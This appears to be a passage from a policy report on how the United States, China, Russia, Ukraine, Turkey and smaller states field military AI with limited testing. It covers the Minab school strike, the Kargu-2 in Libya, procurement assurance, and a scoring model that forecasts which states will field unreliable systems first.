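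Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed, but say the department has not expanded its evaluation staff to match its list of suppliers. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. An order to hurry doesn't remove the bottlenecks Steckler describes, such as old doctrine and scattered data. Meanwhile, Rogelberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the number of Pentagon staff using simpler, commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in about six months, and that the quality of their work is unclear.

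The department has also dismissed a supplier's warning. Crootof (2026) recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that Anthropic told the Pentagon its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Crootof, a law professor, argues that military contractors usually exaggerate what their products can do, so a company that admits a weakness should be believed. The argument is good, but Anthropic was also trying to limit how the military used Claude, so its warning was not purely technical.

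In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI but also more testing. It requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside a system's intended conditions. The robustness requirement directly addresses brittleness. The memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies until early October to propose standard test methods. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

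The memorandum assigns the test methods to the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right to object that it names no office responsible for this work. They also object that it directs no funding to the work. The memorandum gives no independent office the power to hold back a system that fails.

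### A smaller test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check how the armed services test major weapons and to give a second opinion. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop every function the law did not require, which he expected to save $300 million a year.

Published figures for the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office differ. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counts authorised civilian positions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* uses a higher starting figure from the same investigation. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* uses the numbers available on the day Hegseth ordered the cut.

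| Account | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's table of civilian positions | 89 | 30 in June 2025 | 66% |
| Breaking Defense, civilian positions | 126, of which 106 filled | 30 | 76% |
| Defense One, employees | 94 | 30 civilians and 15 service members | 52% |

All three put the number of remaining civilian positions at 30. The gap between 89 and 126 probably comes from administrative staff, whom GAO includes in one of its counts and seems to leave out of the table. Defense One's "half" comes from adding 15 service members to the post-cut figure. Depending on the count, the office lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian positions. By January 2026 it was back up to 45, about half the number in GAO's table before the order.

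The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before some 90 removals, but GAO's yearly figures suggest that it is the number after them. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes per civilian position in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the staff cut.

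Staff told GAO that they now oversee weapons they don't know enough about, and that troops are more likely to receive systems with undocumented faults. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They worry that the services could use a faster route for buying weapons to avoid some operational tests. The staff have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's published findings include no weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught.

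A former senior defence official told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the army, navy and air force run the tests themselves and have strong testing organizations. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, which Hegseth's order did not seem to involve. Eight months later, the Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive some of those standards. The services' testers also have less reason to look for faults that kill people other than their own troops, so an outside check matters more for targeting software.

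### The cost of waiting

Hegseth said the smaller office would get troops what they need faster. In October 2026 he issued a directive to speed up defences against drones, and a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The argument for speed is that soldiers may die while a useful weapon is still in trials.

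Suppose drones kill five soldiers a month at a base, and a new interceptor would stop them. Thirty soldiers would die during six months of trials. If the untested interceptor has a one in ten chance of a fault that would kill 100 people, fielding it immediately would lead to ten deaths on average, so it is the better choice. If the chance is one in three, the average rises to 33 deaths, and testing first is better. The commander has to guess which figure is right, but a few weeks of trials may be enough to tell. The Pentagon's argument is therefore strongest for a short test of a defensive weapon, and it doesn't justify skipping tests.

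It is weaker when a government plans an attack in advance. In February 2026 the United States chose when the war with Iran would begin, and many of its first targets were buildings, which could not move.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, and the first day's pace was about three times the average for that period.

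Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. "Generate" probably overstates Claude's part for fixed sites. Semafor's sources say that these came from lists the military had compiled over decades, and that language models mostly scanned and summarized documents. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement on the role of xAI's Grok in 2,000 strikes (eWeek, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*). The government filed the statement to defend gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to make Grok sound important.

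None of this shows how accurate the systems were. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Stanley says the Pentagon diligently tests its algorithms and that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, but he gives no error rates. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review what the software recommends (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

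A staff shortage is a poor explanation, as it was for Israel's 20-second checks. Reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets for an hour would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, and they could have reviewed the fixed sites before the war began.

### What is known about Minab

The school in Minab was one of the targets on the first day. Reported deaths range from 156, in Newsweek, to 182, in Iranian state media. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had traced the outdated data to the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). The error therefore existed before any software ranked the site.

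Maven then helped carry the error forward. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They said the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. None of these accounts shows that recognition software mistook the school for a base or that a language model contributed to the error.

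It is less clear whether Maven should have caught the error. Torpey reports that nobody is sure why some staff expected it to flag old records. But The New Arab reports that the warnings commanders ignored were alerts built into the targeting platform. If so, the staff had some reason to expect this. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests a better check was possible before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features.

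People could also have caught the mistake. By Crootof's count, the Pentagon hired about 166 staff under the previous administration to reduce civilian harm. By 2026 fewer than 20 remained, and Central Command's group had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Crootof blames the process rather than AI, and the evidence mostly supports this, although faster software left less time to question an old record. United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

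The military was also slow to learn from the strike. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports CNN's finding that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. Central Command restricted access to what investigators had learned while its commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. An American official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November.

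One reason for the silence may be fear of reprisal. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. If American analysts fear delivering bad news, as officers in autocracies are thought to, the United States loses part of its capacity to test, however good its test ranges are.

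A full review of 300 strikes chosen at random from the 13,000 would give a usable estimate of how often the United States hit the wrong thing. If reviewers found three errors, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 2.9%, or roughly 30 to 380 wrong strikes. Without such a sample, the known errors are mainly those that outsiders noticed, such as a destroyed school.

Errors in staff tools can also affect operations. Torpey reports that a special operations analyst relied on a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon parts aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, and that American forces nearly boarded the ship. All the US combatant commands now use Maven, which needs separate tests for each new use, including the logistics and budgeting work described in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

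### China's untried systems

NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. There is little public evidence that China does this. The Chinese systems in the survey by Simmons-Edler and colleagues were all demonstrations, and China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. These facts are only weak evidence that China has not fielded military AI, because an army at peace can field software unnoticed.

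Chinese military writers have complained about the state of their military's AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. The writers worried that the armed forces could not collect and manage enough useful data, and that commanders could not trust systems whose reasoning they did not understand. Some may have exaggerated the problems to attract funding. Still, their complaints resemble American ones about scattered data, and China has no recent combat footage to make up for its data problems.

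One Chinese project illustrates the shortage. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an open model from the American company Meta into a military chatbot, using only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They claimed it performed well but did not explain how they measured this.

Corruption could make test results worthless even where China has good test ranges, because an official who takes a supplier's money has a reason to pass a faulty product. From 2017 to 2022, Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the armed forces' equipment, and he later became defence minister. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for bribery. The case is not direct evidence of corruption in AI contracts, though, and the purges that followed may have made officials more careful.

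The Chinese Communist Party's central control of the military could either slow or speed the fielding of unreliable AI. A party that fears losing command of its army has a reason to keep the choice of targets away from software and junior officers, which slows fielding. China's slow, deliberate adoption of aircraft carriers fits this pattern. But the leadership has set 2027 as a target year for modernizing the armed forces, and officials with a deadline are tempted to report that a system has passed its tests when it has not. In a war, one order could release many systems at once, and their first failures would then happen in combat.

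The evidence points to different problems in the two countries. The United States has the means to test but increasingly chooses not to, and cuts like those of 2025 will leave it without the capacity if experienced testers don't return. China has money, engineers and time, but it lacks combat data and perhaps officials who can safely report a failure. American systems may still be more reliable, but no one publishes the error rates needed to compare them. Hegseth or a successor could rebuild the test office within a few years, while China can't get combat experience without a war.

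## States that buy or copy foreign military AI

Most countries lack America's test ranges and China's large supply of engineers, so they will buy military AI or assemble it from commercial parts. Turkey has become one of the main sellers. Sezer and Gumrukcu (2026), in *Analysis-Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift*, count nearly 40 customer countries, mainly in the Gulf, Africa and Asia, and write that many buyers find Turkish weapons cheaper, quicker to arrive and easier to adapt than the alternatives. Turkey's defence and aviation exports came to $11.2 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026).

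That total covers every kind of weapon, so it doesn't show how much AI Turkey exports. Sales of small attack drones are closer evidence. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, sold its Kargu drone to more than ten countries in 2024, according to Anadolu's *Turkish defense firm STM's drone sold to over 10 countries in 2024* (2025). Another Turkish maker, Skydagger, has exported attack drones to more than 30 countries, according to Yıldırım's *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (2026), which also describes the company's stand at a November arms fair in Bamako that Mali's defence ministry helped to organise. One drone on show flies up to 10 kilometres with a 3-kilogram warhead and has a radio built to resist jamming.

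A pilot flies that drone by hand, but a buyer could add a guidance module like Ukraine's for less than $100. The seller and the module's maker would each have tested their own product, the module perhaps on a different airframe, but nobody would have tested the two together unless the buyer did.

Gulf states buy larger aircraft. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to Chinese armed drones when the United States refused to supply them, and later to Turkish ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*. The sales alone don't show that software helps choose the drones' targets. Both countries are also rich enough to hire evaluators, so importing weapons is a poor measure of how weak a state is at testing them.

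### What comes with the weapon

An importer usually receives the drones, a control station, spare parts and training for operators. It rarely receives the images that trained the recognition software, the records of the maker's trials or the right to inspect the code. The buyer therefore can't tell whether the training images included its terrain or its enemy's vehicles, or how often the software fails even in the seller's conditions. If it can't retrain the software, it must ask the seller to fix any fault it finds, which may mean handing over footage of its own operations.

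Technology transfer may not close these gaps. Saudi Arabia's 2023 order for Akıncı drones from the Turkish company Baykar includes technology transfer, but a licence to build an aircraft doesn't necessarily give the buyer the data behind its software. The seller can also lose access to foreign parts. In April 2021 Canada suspended sales of drone technology to Turkey, accusing it of using Canadian equipment to help Azerbaijan against Armenia, The Eurasian Times reported. If a maker has to replace a camera because it lost its supplier, earlier tests of the recognition software may no longer apply.

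### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supported it with artillery, jammers and drones, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes.

A UN panel of experts described the offensive a year later. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the Red Cross's website, reprints the main paragraphs. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Many news outlets concluded that a machine might have hunted people on its own for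 the first time.

The panel did not establish that. The word "or" leaves open which weapon struck which target. A drone programmed to attack without a link may still have had one during the attack. A reporter for The Verge took the panel's mention of "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the phrase directly follows a mention of their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those. War and the pandemic had forced the investigators to work mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* objects that the investigators could hardly have known the drones were acting alone without intercepting their radio signals. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher who thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous use, accepted that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it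 is operating autonomously.

Turkish officials denied the claim. Military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators then decided whether to strike (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack. He said the software only navigates and tells humans, animals and vehicles apart.

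The denials differ on what the drone could do. Güleryüz said of autonomous technology that "we are not there yet". But according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could technically field the capability. Demir added that Turkish forces never engage a target that cannot be "100% determined". Neither a recognition system nor a human looking at a small screen can be certain of every target.

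A ministry has to find out which decisions a drone's software makes before it can ask how often that software fails. STM's own descriptions of its Kargu drone would not settle the first question. In 2021 the company advertised that learning algorithms on the drone let it respond to targets, including people. On STM's current product page, *KARGU*, the operator performs the whole strike. In a 2025 press release, STM calls a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous" but then describes a test strike under operator control.

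If the Kargu-2 did choose its own targets in Libya, telling fighters from civilians would have been hard. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu notes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that software may learn to recognise uniforms, but fighters in a civil war often wear civilian clothes, and a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his land. Nasu thinks a commander can avoid most of this difficulty by using the drone only where no civilians are present. That would not protect a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender, and the panel described attacks on troops in retreat.

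Libya is therefore weak evidence about how often military AI fails, but better evidence of how quickly a government at war can get advanced weapons from a patron, even if its own organization is poor. The panel called Turkey's technology decisive, but also wrote that Haftar's units were "neither trained nor motivated" to defend against it. The drones' success there is therefore a poor guide to how they would perform against an enemy with good jammers and decoys.

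### Is a combat-proven import safer?

A state that cannot afford to test a foreign drone would probably struggle even more to build a good one. STM advertises its Kargu drone as "combat proven", and a maker with many customers can find faults in the airframe, battery and fuse that a small country would need years to discover. The case for buying is strong for these parts, because they work in much the same way everywhere.

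Armies that buy the same software could also get much better evidence of its reliability by sharing their test results. If 30 armies each ran 30 trials without a failure, each alone could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Their 900 combined trials would rule out rates above about 0.33%, provided the test conditions were similar enough to pool the results. If they don't share results, the seller may be the only one to see them all, and it has little reason to publish the failures.

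Recognition depends more on local conditions, so the advantage of buying can disappear. Suppose an imported drone picks the right object 95% of the time in open desert and 60% of the time in forest. If four-fifths of the buyer's strikes are in forest, the drone is right 67% of the time overall. A cruder local system trained on local forests would do better if it reached 70% overall. These numbers are invented, but Russian jammers defeated Skydio's X2, a certified American drone, in Ukraine, which shows that a good record elsewhere can be misleading.

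A weapon's combat record also depends on the skill of its earlier users. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the Turkish TB2 drone "cheap, hard to hide and plodding" in CSET's *Turkish drone maker Baykar seeks to extend global influence*, and credits its success against Russia to Ukraine's creative use of it. A buyer gets the equipment without those crews, as Brazil found with its dreadnoughts. Ukraine began the war by importing and adapting commercial systems, then moved to domestic production, still mostly with foreign components. A poor state at peace has no front line to learn from, so importing is probably the better choice, provided someone checks the system in local conditions.

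### Asking the seller for proof

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines how governments seek assurance that military AI is lawful, safe and reliable. A government can test a system itself before fielding it, hire a third party to do so, or rely on the supplier through contract terms. Britain began a pilot in November 2025 that combines the first two methods. Its AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai, measures models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

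Contract terms are the cheapest method and the easiest to mistake for testing. Goussac and Boulanin warn that demanding assurances is different from verifying them. A supplier could truthfully promise 95% accuracy on its own images, and a buyer without testers couldn't find out that accuracy is only 60% in the buyer's forests. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and write into the contract what the supplier must prove.

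A study of Ukraine, the United States and Britain found it unclear how even these states, which have more technical expertise than most importers, can keep their commitments to responsible AI while buying faster. Ukrainian units can buy directly from Brave1, an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. Products must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. A ministry ordering 200 drones has much less power over a supplier than the Pentagon does. It may have more success asking for a test file that the seller has already prepared for its home country's army, since another copy costs almost nothing.

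Importers that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also have a legal reason to ask what the software recognises and how it errs. Article 36 requires them to determine, when acquiring a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful, and a reviewer can't do that without this information. The protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear whether a software update requires another review. That question will come up often, because some companies now sell AI as a service and change it continuously through the cloud.

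A buyer can still learn a good deal without seeing the code. STM says a Kargu can abort its mission and return home. Testers could place decoys and civilian vehicles on a range, record which object the software selects and tracks, and then call off the dive. At 40 flights a day, 300 flights would take eight days and use mainly battery charge. If none produced an error, testers could rule out an error rate above 1% for one set of conditions. The tests would not detect errors that occur in the last seconds of a dive.

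### Building under sanctions

Iran and North Korea can't buy openly from most arms makers, so they copy foreign weapons, smuggle them in or build their own. Sanctions block drone electronics less effectively than complete weapons, as the Nvidia modules in Russian drones show. Iran also exports its Shahed drones, but their wide use is poor evidence that Iran has fielded unreliable AI, because the basic model needs no recognition software.

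A sanctioned state has fewer outside evaluators, and if a test goes badly it can't simply buy a better product. But it controls its own designs and can correct them without waiting for a foreign company, as Iran may have done with its missiles between its two attacks on Israel in 2024.

There is even less evidence about North Korea. Its state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. A demonstration for a dictator is a bad test, because the engineers choose the target and have every reason to make sure the drone hits it. It also doesn't show that North Korea has fielded the drones. The country's poverty and isolation make it likely to field untested software, but there is no good public evidence that its units have used any in combat.

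### Indonesia and Singapore

Wyatt (2020), in *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, applied adoption-capacity theory to two Southeast Asian states that face many of the same threats and worry mainly about those from non-state groups, such as terrorists and pirates. Wyatt rated their finances and access to foreign arms as equal, but found that they differ in what they can do with a weapon once they have it.

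| Factor | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Financial capacity | Medium | Medium |
| Access to foreign arms | Medium | Medium |
| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Investment in experiments | Low | High |
| Adapting foreign doctrine | Little evidence, but improving | Strong record |

Singapore buys advanced weapons abroad and modifies them at home, as it did when it upgraded the navigation and weapons of its American F-5 fighters. Its armed forces assess new equipment slowly and carefully. Wyatt says this caution may slow the adoption of radical innovations, but it should also make Singapore less likely to field a system without knowing its failure rate. Indonesia is more likely to buy complete systems off the shelf. It has little money for experiments, so it would depend more on what the seller tells it.

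Wyatt did not expect Indonesia to be an early adopter of fully autonomous weapons, and thought that remotely piloted drones or a policy of neutrality would suit it better. Indonesia had low capacity but no pressing need, so it could wait. Low capacity leads to careless fielding only if a state also wants the weapon soon.

Wyatt wrote before the war in Ukraine made guidance modules cheap, so waiting may now be less attractive. A review of Wyatt's later book, Air University Press' *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, cautions that even if autonomy is inexpensive, the aircraft and ships that carry it are not. This objection is good for long-range systems but weak for a $480 drone. Governments in the region have also said little about the limits they would accept. *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (Liu, 2025) describes their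 positions on autonomous weapons as unclear.

A crisis could change both countries' behaviour. Wyatt cites the security scholars Barry Desker and Richard Bitzinger, who argue that an attack threatening Singapore's survival would override its leaders' political concerns about armed uncrewed systems. The two armed forces also remain wary of each other, and Wyatt expects that if either deployed autonomous weapons, the other would try to copy or counter them.

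## A forecast by type of state

Indonesia and Sudan would both struggle to test an imported drone, but only Sudan is fighting a war in which the drone could matter next week. A forecast therefore has to combine what a state can get, how much it wants to hurry and how well it checks. One simple way to do this is to score each state from 0 to 1 on these factors and multiply:

score = *A* × *P* × (1 − *S*)

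*A* is access to AI, or how easily a state can build, buy or adapt the software and the weapon or network around it. *P* is pressure to field, or how much its leaders believe they would lose by waiting. *S* is the testing capacity the state actually uses, so a state with excellent test ranges that skips its trials gets a low *S*. An *S* of 1 would mean the army knows how often a system hits the wrong people or objects in the conditions where it is used, and withdraws it when the rate is too high.

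Multiplying the factors makes sense because any one of them can prevent a state from fielding unreliable AI. An army without access has nothing to field, an army with no reason to hurry can leave the software unused, and an army that tests fully will find the faults before fielding the software. Adding the factors would give a peaceful state most of a point for its lack of testers alone, even if it never used the weapon.

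Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, take the same approach to the dangers of smaller wars. For example, they multiply how often terrorists attempt an attack, how often attempts succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. They warn that their ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, and that a cause that affects two factors may be counted twice.

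Both warnings apply here. War raises *P*, but it also attracts weapons and so raises *A*. The United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports, according to data from the Stockholm institute SIPRI reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). A long war can also wear down the offices that would do the testing, which lowers *S*. The scores are therefore good for ranking states and spotting large gaps, but a state that scores 0.4 is not twice as likely to field bad software as one that scores 0.2.

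### Eight states and their scores

The scores are judgments, not measurements. They describe December 2026, except for Israel's, which describe the months after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

| Type of state | Example | *A* | *P* | *S* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power in a long war | Russia | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Capable state at war with a stronger rival | Ukraine | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
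| Strong state just after a surprise attack | Israel | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Importer in a local conflict | Sudan | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Leading power that waives tests | United States | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Regional power that builds and exports | Turkey | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Leading power without recent combat | China | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Poorer state at peace | Indonesia | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

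Russia trails in large general models, but Dubow (2026) argues in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that it has become a leader in applying machine learning to war by investing in narrow uses. Hardware is no great obstacle. Resale markets supply Nvidia's small computers, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Kryzhanivska (2026) adds in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian guidance systems also run on a single-board computer costing about $100.

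Russia's *S* is low mainly because of an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, explained that Ukraine jams satellite navigation and radio links over the capital, so the drones relied on their own guidance and struck "anywhere". The attack damaged four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy.

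A Ukrainian official has a motive to describe Russian attacks as random, and falling wreckage from intercepted drones may have caused some of the damage. If Russia mainly wanted to frighten the city, scattered hits would not count as software failures. But nothing suggests that Russia required the software to tell an embassy from a fuel depot before launching it over a capital. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia attacks in daylight so that it can calibrate the guidance and study the impacts in videos residents post. If he is right, Russia does test its drones, but only after fielding them, so its *S* should stay a little above zero.

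Ukraine gets the highest *P* because it is fighting for its survival with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones now account for more than 95% of its battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Shortages of computing power and specialists keep its *A* below 1. Its *S* is twice Russia's because soldiers quickly drop systems that miss and tell manufacturers why, although they seldom learn when a drone hit the wrong thing. Israel had a similar gap in its feedback because it checked a sample of the people Lavender marked but rarely counted the civilians its strikes killed.

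Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that both sides are still acquiring armed drones and loitering munitions while the United States tries to extend a UN arms embargo to the whole country. *Inside Sudan's Drone Warfare Laboratory* (Zaidan and Parcover, 2026) describes the war as a testing ground for competing Chinese and Turkish systems. None of this shows that software chooses targets there. Sudan's *A* of 0.4 is the least certain number in the table, because a drone bought as remotely piloted may need only a cheap module to choose targets itself.

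The United States has the best access, but no enemy forced it to hurry, and its *P* is based on orders to act as if it were at war. Its *S* of 0.5 averages the armed services' strong testing organizations with a shrunken oversight office and a board that can waive requirements. Some of its tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the standard scale for judging technology readiness was designed mainly for hardware. A programme can earn a high rating for successfully fitting an AI component into a vehicle even if the algorithm still has unresolved faults.

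The remaining scores rest on less evidence. Turkey's exporters have commercial reasons to sell quickly, but their country is not fighting for its survival, and outsiders cannot judge their tests. China has a 2027 deadline for modernizing its forces, good test ranges and little recent combat to test against. Indonesia represents poorer states at peace because Wyatt documented its capacity, but it is a middle-income country. A much poorer country at peace, such as Malawi, would have even less access and so a lower score.

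### What changes when one score moves by 0.2

Reasonable people could disagree with any of these numbers by 0.2. The next table raises or lowers one score of one state at a time by that much, keeping it between 0 and 1 and the other states unchanged.

| State | Lowest and highest score | Places it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.43 to 0.72 | First to joint second |
| Ukraine | 0.32 to 0.64 | First to fourth |
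| Israel | 0.29 to 0.58 | Joint first to fourth |
| Sudan | 0.16 to 0.49 | Second to sixth |
| United States | 0.15 to 0.35 | Fourth to sixth |
| Turkey | 0.08 to 0.25 | Fifth to seventh |
| China | 0.05 to 0.23 | Sixth to seventh |
| Indonesia | 0 to 0.10 | Eighth |

Sudan moves furthest, because a change of 0.2 is proportionally larger when the starting value is small. If its access rose from 0.4 to 0.6, its score would rise by half, to 0.49, and it would pass Ukraine. If its access fell to 0.2, its score would halve and it would drop below Turkey. Russia would lose first place to Ukraine if its *S* were 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the Luzghin theory gives some reason to think it might be. The United States would overtake Sudan if its pressure rose to 0.7 or its *S* fell to 0.3.

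Other results are less sensitive to changes in the scores. No single change brings the United States, Turkey, China or Indonesia into the top three. Indonesia stays last after any single change and would need two at once to move up. A border crisis could bring its access to 0.6 and its pressure to 0.3, which would give it a score of 0.144, narrowly above China's.

### Do outmatched states go first?

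Recent events give little support to the prediction that capable states facing a stronger, hated rival will field unreliable AI first. The race models naturally suggest this, and also that the poorest states will come late. Dated events are a fairer test than scores, which can't test the prediction properly because they already contain a judgment about who hurries. Israel used Lavender's list from late 2023 against a far weaker enemy. Russia was launching drones that chose their own targets by 2025, against a smaller country. The United States chose when to attack Iran in 2026. Ukraine is the only clear case of an outmatched state among them, and its most widely used systems leave the choice of target to a pilot.

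Capable states field less reliable military AI first when their leaders believe they cannot wait. Leaders can come to believe this because they face a stronger rival, but also because of a surprise attack, a stalled offensive or a minister's order. This is a better forecast than the claim that laggards go first. Russia could be called a laggard because it was behind Ukraine in systems for sharing battlefield data, but almost every army at war is behind its enemy in something, so a definition that broad would not help predict which states go first.

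The prediction that the poorest states will be late to field less reliable military AI holds for states at peace but is doubtful for states at war. RANE, a risk-analysis company, made a similar forecast in *The Drivers and Constraints to the Proliferation of Autonomous Military AI Systems* (2024). It expected global powers willing to test in war zones to lead, with smaller and poorer countries behind at first. Russia has behaved as RANE expected, but Ukraine fits less well because its small companies, not a global power's arms industry, made drone guidance cheap.

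Other forecasters expected later dates. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a member of the G20, a group of large economies, would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval. The 17 users who answered gave a median date of May 2031 and a one in four chance of it happening before late April 2029. According to Ukrainian accounts, Russia did so with experimental drones nearly five years before the median date. Forecast dates should allow for armies at war fielding such weapons without the announcement, doctrine or budget line that outsiders tend to wait for.

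### The case that poverty is enough

The simpler claim that poverty itself predicts early unreliable fielding is stronger than Indonesia's last place suggests. Poor states have the fewest testers, and high prices used to keep them from fielding guided weapons they had not tested properly. A state that could not afford a guided missile in 1995 did not need to know how often one failed. Now that guidance software can run on a $100 computer, poor states can field such weapons but still cannot afford thousands of trials.

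Poverty may also create the pressure. Civil wars are more common in poor countries, and Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. They add that a long war can weaken a fragile state's institutions, and that the state may then be tempted to use AI in place of the analysts and planners it has lost. The earliest disputed case also comes from a civil war. If a Kargu-2 drone did choose its own targets in Libya in 2020, it did so on behalf of the government of a divided country, which was using weapons from a patron.

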